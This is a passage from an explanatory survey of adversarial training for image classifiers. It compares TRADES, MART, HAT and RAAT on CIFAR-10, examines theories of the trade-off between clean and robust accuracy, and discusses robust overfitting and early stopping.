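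Robust accuracy depends heavily on using the worst change to the image. An earlier method penalised changes in the prediction under random noise. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it had 94.64% clean accuracy but 0.15% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. They also tested training on a mixture of clean and altered images, which Kurakin and colleagues had used on ImageNet. This reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES with β = 6.

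### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues derived the loss from a theorem about classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. Let φ be a loss that training can minimise in place of the count of errors, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). Then

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) · f(x + δ) / λ ) ]

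The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. R_φ(f) is the average of φ(f(x) · y) over clean inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it leaves the value unchanged.

The expression with ψ⁻¹ bounds the excess natural error, by an older result in statistics. The average on the far right bounds the boundary error because every image that counts towards boundary error contributes a term of at least 1. If a permitted change flips the sign of the score, the product f(x) · f(x + δ) is zero or negative, and the hinge loss of such a number is at least 1.

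The theorem holds for every data distribution, every classifier f and every positive λ. It assumes only that φ is never negative, is at least 1 at zero, and is classification-calibrated, meaning that whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge and logistic losses both qualify. A companion theorem shows that for losses that approach zero as their argument grows, some distribution and classifier bring the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close together, so no smaller bound of this kind could hold in every case.

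The bound can still be loose on a particular dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested it on handwritten 1s and 3s, where the robust error was only about 0.006. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007. Zhang and colleagues considered this gap very small, but it made the bound roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

The theorem explains the form of the TRADES loss, but it does not cover TRADES as used in practice, so the evidence that TRADES works comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension from two classes to many as a heuristic, and they drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on the choice of λ to make up for it. As in Mądry and colleagues' training, PGD may also miss the worst change, and the bound then no longer holds. The bound also depends on R*_φ, the best loss that any function could achieve. A network of fixed design may be unable to come near that loss, and the bound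 then stays large however long training lasts. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that consistency guarantees over all possible functions are not relevant to a learner restricted to a narrower family. Zhong derives bounds for specific families and reports that a loss based on this theory beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested.

### Raising β

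Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Six of the results are below, with the boundary error worked out from the two accuracies:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
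| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β increases in the table, clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises, but the gain in robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost gets steadily smaller. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, that gain is about 4.2 points. Between β = 4 and β = 5, it is a third of a point, and the total increase in robust accuracy, 0.39 points, is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. On handwritten digits, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

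On the larger WideResNet-34-10, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network in the same test. Row 67 is the version with β = 6, so its lower clean accuracy reflects the choice of a higher β.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a very different network, a transformer that they trained with the help of 50 million generated images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

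| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 23.99% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.04% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.01% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.41% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.38% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points, or nine test images out of 10,000. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.28 points and robust accuracy by 0.62.

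Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, so raising β improves robust accuracy only while boundary error falls faster than natural error grows. Each increase in β in the table lowered boundary error, as intended. But robust accuracy dropped between β = 3 and β = 6, because boundary error fell by only 0.66 points while natural error rose by 1.28.

β is therefore a real control only over part of its range. For this transformer, nobody who cares about either accuracy would pick 4, 5 or 6, since 3 is better on both. Wu and colleagues chose 3, but 2 looks at least as sensible, because a gap of nine images could easily come from the randomness of training. They did not report any value below 2, so an even better exchange may lie there.

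The useful range of β also varies from one network to another. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found β = 5 best for a WideResNet, and they used 5 for CIFAR-100. A value from one paper is thus a poor guide to another network or dataset, and testing each new value requires training the network again from the start.

### MART

Strictly speaking, an adversarial example exists only for an image that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether training should treat misclassified images differently. They trained a small network with ten-step PGD, then selected the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. They retrained the network, changing the training for one set at a time. Robust accuracy dropped drastically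 when they left the misclassified images unperturbed, but hardly changed when they left the correctly classified ones unperturbed. Adding a KL term like the one in TRADES raised robust accuracy when applied to either set, and by much more for the misclassified images.

Their method, MART, turns this into a loss. With x′ as the image that PGD produces, it is

BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

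The factor 1 − p_y(x) is one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image, so the KL term has a weight of 0.1 for a ship recognised with probability 0.9 and 0.8 for a ship recognised with probability 0.2. Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds the penalty −ln(1 − q) to the usual cross-entropy, where q is the highest probability the network gives any wrong class on x′. MART has no separate cross-entropy term for the clean image, and it was designed more to raise robust accuracy than to protect clean accuracy.

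In their own test on a ResNet-18, Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 83.07% clean accuracy for MART and 54.87% accuracy under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, compared with 82.90% and 48.29% for TRADES. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD against MART, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

Wang, Zou and colleagues also used MART to train a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, and compared it with a network of the same design that another group had trained with TRADES on the same amount of extra data. Under 20 steps of PGD, the MART network had the higher robust accuracy, 65.04% against 63.10%. Under AutoAttack the order is reversed, and RobustBench lists the MART network at 56.29% and the TRADES network at 59.53%. The MART network on RobustBench may be a different checkpoint, since its clean accuracy is 87.50% and the paper reports 86.30%,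 but that is unlikely to account for a drop of almost nine points.

### Helper-based training

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than necessary in certain attack directions, and that this hurts clean accuracy. The TRADES loss doesn't prevent this, because a boundary far beyond ε satisfies the stability term as well as one slightly beyond it.

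Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) keeps the TRADES loss and adds a term for helper images with wrong labels. A helper image is the original plus twice the change that the attack found, x + 2δ. The TRADES loss trains the network to keep its prediction for changes up to the limit ε. Training on the helper images, which lie further out, moves the decision boundary back towards that limit.

HAT can be compared fairly closely with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* on RobustBench, because both methods have entries with the same two architectures and a million generated images each. On a PreActResNet-18, HAT has 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, against 83.53% and 56.66%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, it has 88.16% and 60.97%, against 87.33% and 60.73%. HAT is ahead on both measures with both networks, and its gain in clean accuracy is four times as large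 on the smaller one. But the entries come from different groups, so other parts of the training recipe may have contributed. HAT also fell 35 places in the ranking when OODRobustBench changed the photographs and attacks.

### Robust Alignment

Researchers disagree about how to treat images close to the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight in training, while others, including HAT, limit how far the boundary moves. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the contribution of images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening or removing the training attack on those images hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable weak attack improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

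Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), therefore first attacks each image at a tenth of the limit. If this fools the network, RAAT trains on that image. Otherwise, it trains on one attacked at full strength. RAAT also makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies in random proportions. It trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the two clean copies. For example, if those predictions give "ship" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target for an equal blend is 0.8. A variant, RAAT++, adds the boosted cross-entropy and weighted KL term from MART.

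Wang, Ye and colleagues retrained the older methods too, with the same networks, data and settings, which makes this the fairest comparison of the losses. Cons-AT, one of the methods, asks for similar predictions on attacked versions of two copies of an image. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are:

| Loss | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
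|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

TRADES's nine-point lead in robust accuracy over Mądry and colleagues' network shrinks to 0.9 points here, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower on the small network and 2.1 points lower on the large one. Much of the original lead probably came from other parts of the training recipe. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that TRADES and later PGD training differ in details such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and that PGD training with a better recipe is far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original. MART has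 lower clean and robust accuracy than TRADES on both networks, although it was ahead under ten steps of PGD.

RAAT improves on plain PGD training by 0.8 points of clean and 1.2 points of robust accuracy on the ResNet-18. On the WideResNet, it gains 0.8 points of robust accuracy at practically the same clean accuracy, which brings it within 0.12 points of TRADES's robust accuracy with 2.2 points more clean accuracy than TRADES. Its lead over Cons-AT on the ResNet-18, 0.27 and 0.22 points, is no larger than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, Cons-AT has 60.84% clean accuracy and RAAT has 59.89%, and their robust accuracies are almost equal.

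Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between images and the network's internal features. These results show that the two changes help, but they don't directly test that explanation.

Their comparison with HAT is weaker because they copied HAT's figures from earlier papers. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, HAT has 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, and RAAT has 58.53% and 25.65%. They rank methods by the mean of the two accuracies, which puts RAAT first at 42.09 and HAT at 41.47. The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally. If clean accuracy counted three times as much, HAT would be slightly ahead.

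## Tsipras et al.'s toy problem: is the trade-off unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a toy problem in which clean and robust accuracy conflict even though the attacker, unlike the one in the stripes example, never changes the true label. Researchers accept their theorem but disagree about whether photographs resemble the toy problem.

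### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1

If the labels stand for "ship" and "frog", x₁ could be the visible outline, and the other features could be faint patterns in the pixels. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. The average has the wrong sign 0.13% of the time, so a classifier that uses its sign has a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

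Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, so its mean becomes −0.03·y. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The attacker cannot flip x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues round the averaging classifier's clean accuracy to more than 99% and its robust accuracy to at most 1%.

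Whether clean and robust accuracy conflict depends on the size of ε relative to η. With ε = 0.01, the average stays two standard deviations on the correct side, so the averaging classifier has 97.7% robust accuracy. It then beats the strong feature on both clean and robust accuracy.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

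p / (1 − p) · δ

when ε is at least 2η. For p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.6% |

The 96% and 99% lines match the figures given by Tsipras et al. The strong feature alone reaches the limit in the first line.

The proof uses only the attack described above. Moving each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label gives the weak features of a +1 input exactly the distribution they have in a −1 input, and the reverse. Divide the clean inputs into two groups. In a share p of them, x₁ points to the same label as the weak features, and in the remaining share 1 − p it points to the other label. Let a be the classifier's error rate in the agreeing group and b its error rate in the disagreeing group. Then

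clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

After the attack, an input from the agreeing group looks like a clean input from the disagreeing group with the opposite label. The classifier gets it right exactly when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens with frequency b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs from the disagreeing group right with frequency a. So

accuracy under attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a

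Multiplying the clean error by p / (1 − p) gives p·b + p²/(1 − p)·a. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the product is at least the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

The proof holds for any type of classifier and any amount of training data, so even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution has to give up clean accuracy to become robust.

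### What adversarial training does in this problem

Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a linear classifier on this problem when the weak features are slightly stronger (η at least 4/√d). Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero and scores p on both, because, as Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for logistic regression showed, a feature is worth using only if its link to the label exceeds ε.

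Tsipras et al. checked this on handwritten 5s and 7s with ε = 0.2. The ordinary linear classifier used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation was above a threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The test figures for the adversarially trained classifier contain an error, because its robust accuracy (74.65%) is higher than its clean accuracy (70.05%), which is impossible.

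On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of their ResNet fell as the attack used in training grew stronger, from 92.20% without an attack to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. One would expect this decline from the toy problem, but also from most other explanations of the trade-off.

### Fragile features in real photographs

The toy problem matters for image classification only if photographs contain features like the weak ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change. Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

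1. Take a training image, such as a ship, and choose a target class, such as frog.
2. Change the image slightly so that a standard network classifies it as a frog.
3. Label the changed image "frog", although a person still sees a ship.
4. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these relabelled images only.
5. Test it on the original test photographs with their correct labels.

With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the real test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The training labels would look random to a person, so the small changes must have carried information that also helps to classify real photographs. In a harder version, each class had a fixed target, so that every ship was labelled a frog, for example, and the visible content was consistently misleading. The network still reached 43.7%. This result is stronger evidence, because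 Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information could leak into the changes in the random version.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are real. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with networks trained on labelled images, so the features may partly reflect that kind of training.

Even if photographs contain fragile features, there need not be a trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some settings very similar to theirs, ordinary training picks fragile features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds that classifier. The loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable only if the robust features are not enough to determine the label.

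### The distance between classes

If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point between them, and no classifier can be right about both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether this happens in real datasets. For each image, they found the nearest image from another class by ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance found:

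| Dataset | Usual ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad classes such as dog and fish. The figures exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance is more than 2ε.

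Yang and colleagues then proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate on every image and robust to any change smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest unaltered image. A ship altered by less than r is still less than r from the original ship, and it is more than r from every image of another class because the original was at least 2r from all of those. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

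Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They argue that the classes in the toy problem overlap because normal distributions extend without limit, while real classes are separate.

The measurement does not support so strong a conclusion, because differently labeled inputs in a finite sample from the toy problem would also be more than 2ε apart. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs typically differ by about 5.5 in the feature where they differ most. Even among 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4 apart, while 2ε is only 0.12. Yet, by the theorem, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs from that distribution. In high dimensions, sampled points lie far apart whether or not the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets rather than the underlying distributions,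 and that their result does not imply perfect accuracy on those distributions.

Their experiments suggest that poor generalisation from training to test images is another cause of the loss. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy under ten PGD steps from 48.58% to 52.32%, and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. All these networks remained well below the 93.81% clean accuracy of ordinary, non-adversarial training, so dropout recovered only a small part of the loss.

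### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training data can hurt even if a perfect predictor exists and every added label is correct. Their smallest example predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight but not the first two. The method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0.

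Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75

A third training point, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine both weights and remove the error. In this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the altered images push the model towards a solution that fits them but is worse on other images, and enough data would eliminate the loss in accuracy.

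Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this describes image classification better than the toy problem does. People recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble, so a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that on some benchmarks people make more mistakes than the best networks, perhaps because people ignore the fragile features that the networks use.

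On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled training images grew. They also tested a remedy called robust self-training, in which a standard network labels extra unlabelled images and a second network trains adversarially on all the images. They proved that this never increases the clean error for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, adversarial training had a clean accuracy 4.6 points below that of ordinary training on the same data. Without the extra images, the gap was 7.9 points.

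*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) links this explanation to the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. For certain well-separated classes, the number of examples a linear classifier needs for robust accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number it needs for clean accuracy doesn't depend on the number of features. So even when a robust classifier exists, finding it can take far more data than finding an accurate one.

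### A different definition of robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off to the training objective. Mądry and colleagues' objective trains the network to give every altered version of an image the same label probabilities as the original. Suppose a blurry photograph has a 0.9 probability of being a ship, and a slightly altered version is truly more ambiguous, with a probability of 0.6. The objective still penalises a network that correctly outputs 0.6 for the altered version. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise the objective, and training produces a network whose predictions vary too little.

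Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's output at each altered image with the true probabilities at that same image:

SCORE = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p_true(x′) ‖ p_network(x′) ) ]

Under SCORE, a network that outputs the true probabilities has zero error. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a small network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual objective did not.

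Nobody knows the true probabilities of photographs, so Pang and colleagues cannot minimise SCORE directly. They proved that replacing the KL divergence with a proper distance, such as Euclidean distance, keeps SCORE within a constant C of the usual error, where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the permitted range. Once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further forces SCORE up, which they offer as one explanation of robust overfitting. In their one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached about that value. For real images they replaced the KL divergence with squared error, and their networks, trained with a million generated images, ranked near the top of RobustBench.

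That success is evidence for the loss function more than for the new definition, because RobustBench still counts a network's answer as wrong if it differs from the original label. In the toy problem, x₁ in a typical input still points to the original label after the attack, but the weak features point the other way, and under the distribution the odds favour the other label by about three million to one. A classifier that switches its answer therefore has almost no SCORE error, and the trade-off disappears. But if the weak features are invisible pixel patterns and the picture still shows a ship, the new answer is a mistake that SCORE would not count.

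### When the limit is too large

A permitted change can also alter the class a person sees in an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, images whose true class has changed while the network's answer stays the same. If ε is large enough to allow such changes, a network can reach perfect robust accuracy only by misclassifying these images.

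They tested this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 and 0.4. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

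Tramèr and colleagues then tested the ε = 0.4 digits on a network proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of that size. As the proof would suggest, the network gave the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that altered which digit people saw, and keeping the original label is wrong in those cases. Undefended networks did better. On the automatic examples at ε = 0.3 that had changed people's answers, a standard ResNet-18 gave the new label 33% of the time and an adversarially trained network never did.

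This explains lost accuracy on altered images more directly than lost accuracy on clean ones. The digit networks still classified clean digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a dataset can contain features that are too robust. In their own variant of the toy problem, one feature predicts the label well in the collected data, even after very large changes to the input, but has little to do with the true class in general. A network that relies on this feature scores well on both clean and robust accuracy, but its predictions stay the same when an image changes in ways that people notice.

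On CIFAR-10, according to the research they cite, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are well above the usual limit of 8/255, so excessive invariance probably accounts for little of the loss at that limit. But Tramèr and colleagues found that digit networks trained with small limits were already more vulnerable to these examples than undefended ones.

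### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The toy problem is still the standard example of the trade-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a version of it to illustrate the point, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites it alongside Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. Newer theoretical work has focused on when clean accuracy drops and by how much.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, start from an argument by Preetum Nakkiran, who blamed the trade-off on classifiers that are too simple. They allow any decision boundary between two classes and compare the one with the lowest clean error to the one with the lowest robust error. Within any bounded region, the two are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the boundary with the lowest clean error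 is smooth. The two boundaries are therefore close when ε is small.

This doesn't contradict the toy problem. Morris and colleagues hold the data fixed and let ε shrink, and their constant can grow with the number of features. In the toy problem, the conflict arises because many features together predict the label while ε stays at least twice the mean of each. Morris and colleagues say the toy problem's result is about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers.

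Their guarantee for finite data assumes at least (1/ε)^(1.5·d) training examples for d features, up to a constant factor. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. Training may need far fewer examples, but no real dataset of photographs is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

Other results show a permanent loss in clean accuracy. For classes that follow normal distributions, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds that adversarial training has a fixed excess of clean error even with unlimited data, because the direction that best separates the classes under attack differs from the one that best separates them on clean data. In the simplest case, however, the two directions coincide and nothing is lost. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal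 Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier result of the same kind by Javanmard and colleagues, who derived limits for linear models that hold for any training algorithm.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds a threshold like the one in the toy problem. In its model, when ε is larger than the mean of the features, adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. When ε is smaller than the mean, adding hard examples lowers both accuracies, so the two no longer conflict.

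*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, by Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, derives exact formulas for linear classifiers with many features. When data are scarce, the choice of regularisation, the penalty that steers training towards simple solutions, matters more as ε grows. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' example, where the preference for small weights caused the loss of accuracy.

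Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the trade-off to the network's last layer. This layer usually multiplies the features by weights, which makes it sensitive to small differences between classes and to attacks. A layer that instead measures the distance to each class's average is less sensitive to both. In Wang's test, an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 with such a layer kept much more accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the images were changed very slightly. The test used only one gradient-based attack, so gradient masking could explain part of the difference.

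### Which claims can be true together

The theorems are compatible, because they concern different distributions and different sizes of ε. Researchers disagree about which of them describes photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that some loss of clean accuracy may remain even with unlimited data, while Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that it would vanish.

Their experiments also seem to disagree. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images but lowers it when there are many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrinks as data increase. Both results could hold if the drop first grows with more data and then shrinks. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved this pattern for a simple model with weak attacks, where the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training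 finally disappears. With strong attacks, the gap remains. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show whether its gap would disappear with more data.

If the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured are read as safe limits, they conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' human study. Digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in the training data, which suggests that changes of up to 0.37 are harmless. But handmade changes of 0.3 altered people's answers for about a quarter of the digits. This can happen because images between the classes exist even though the dataset contains none. For CIFAR-10, the same reading gives a limit of 27/255, slightly above the 25/255 that can fool people. Both results are compatible with a robust and accurate classifier at 8/255.

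If Yang and colleagues' explanation is right, Pang and colleagues' definition also makes little difference. If no change of 8/255 alters what a photograph shows, the true probabilities barely vary within that range, so C is close to zero and SCORE is almost the same as the usual error. The new definition matters only if many 32-by-32-pixel photographs are ambiguous enough for small changes to shift their true probabilities.

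Ilyas and colleagues' evidence is consistent with the trade-off being either avoidable or unavoidable. It helps explain why a network loses accuracy when adversarial training removes fragile features, but not whether a network with enough data could make up the loss from robust ones. Zhang and colleagues' split of robust error into natural and boundary error does not settle the question either, because it holds for every classifier. Settling it for CIFAR-10 would require finding out how accurately the features that survive a change of 8/255 can determine the label. If that accuracy is below what standard networks reach, some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable at that limit.

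## More images and larger networks on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it has too few images to learn from. If so, adding images should raise both clean and robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it did. In the RobustBench table of April 2026, a 2020 network in row 65 has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, while the 2024 network in row 1 has 93.68% and 73.71%. Most of the difference comes from added images and networks large enough to learn from them.

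### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (row 65) that adversarially trained networks get worse on test images when training goes on for a long time, which seldom happens to ordinary networks. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of the test images correctly under ten steps of PGD. The loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but robust accuracy on test images dropped to 48.6% by the end of training.

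They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4% at the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother accuracy curves, but with the same decline and a lower peak.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images with a PreActResNet-18. The checkpoint that did best on the test images had 53.3%, so a small validation set is enough to find a good stopping point.

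With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES, reaching 57.7% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack for which Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% with TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the nine-point gap on RobustBench between Mądry and colleagues' network and the TRADES network is therefore probably due to when training stopped.

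A plausible explanation is that once the learning rate drops, the network can fit details of individual attacked training images that don't carry over to new ones. The usual methods for reducing overfitting helped less than stopping early. At the end of training, a PreActResNet-18 had 44.8% robust accuracy with the best weight decay, 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 51.2% with Cutout, which masks part of each image. Larger networks overfitted too, although their peak robust accuracy was higher. Only early stopping combined with additional photographs clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8% robust accuracy.

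Weight averaging is a second remedy. After each update, the program also updates a running average of the weights:

average ← 0.995 · average + 0.005 · current weights

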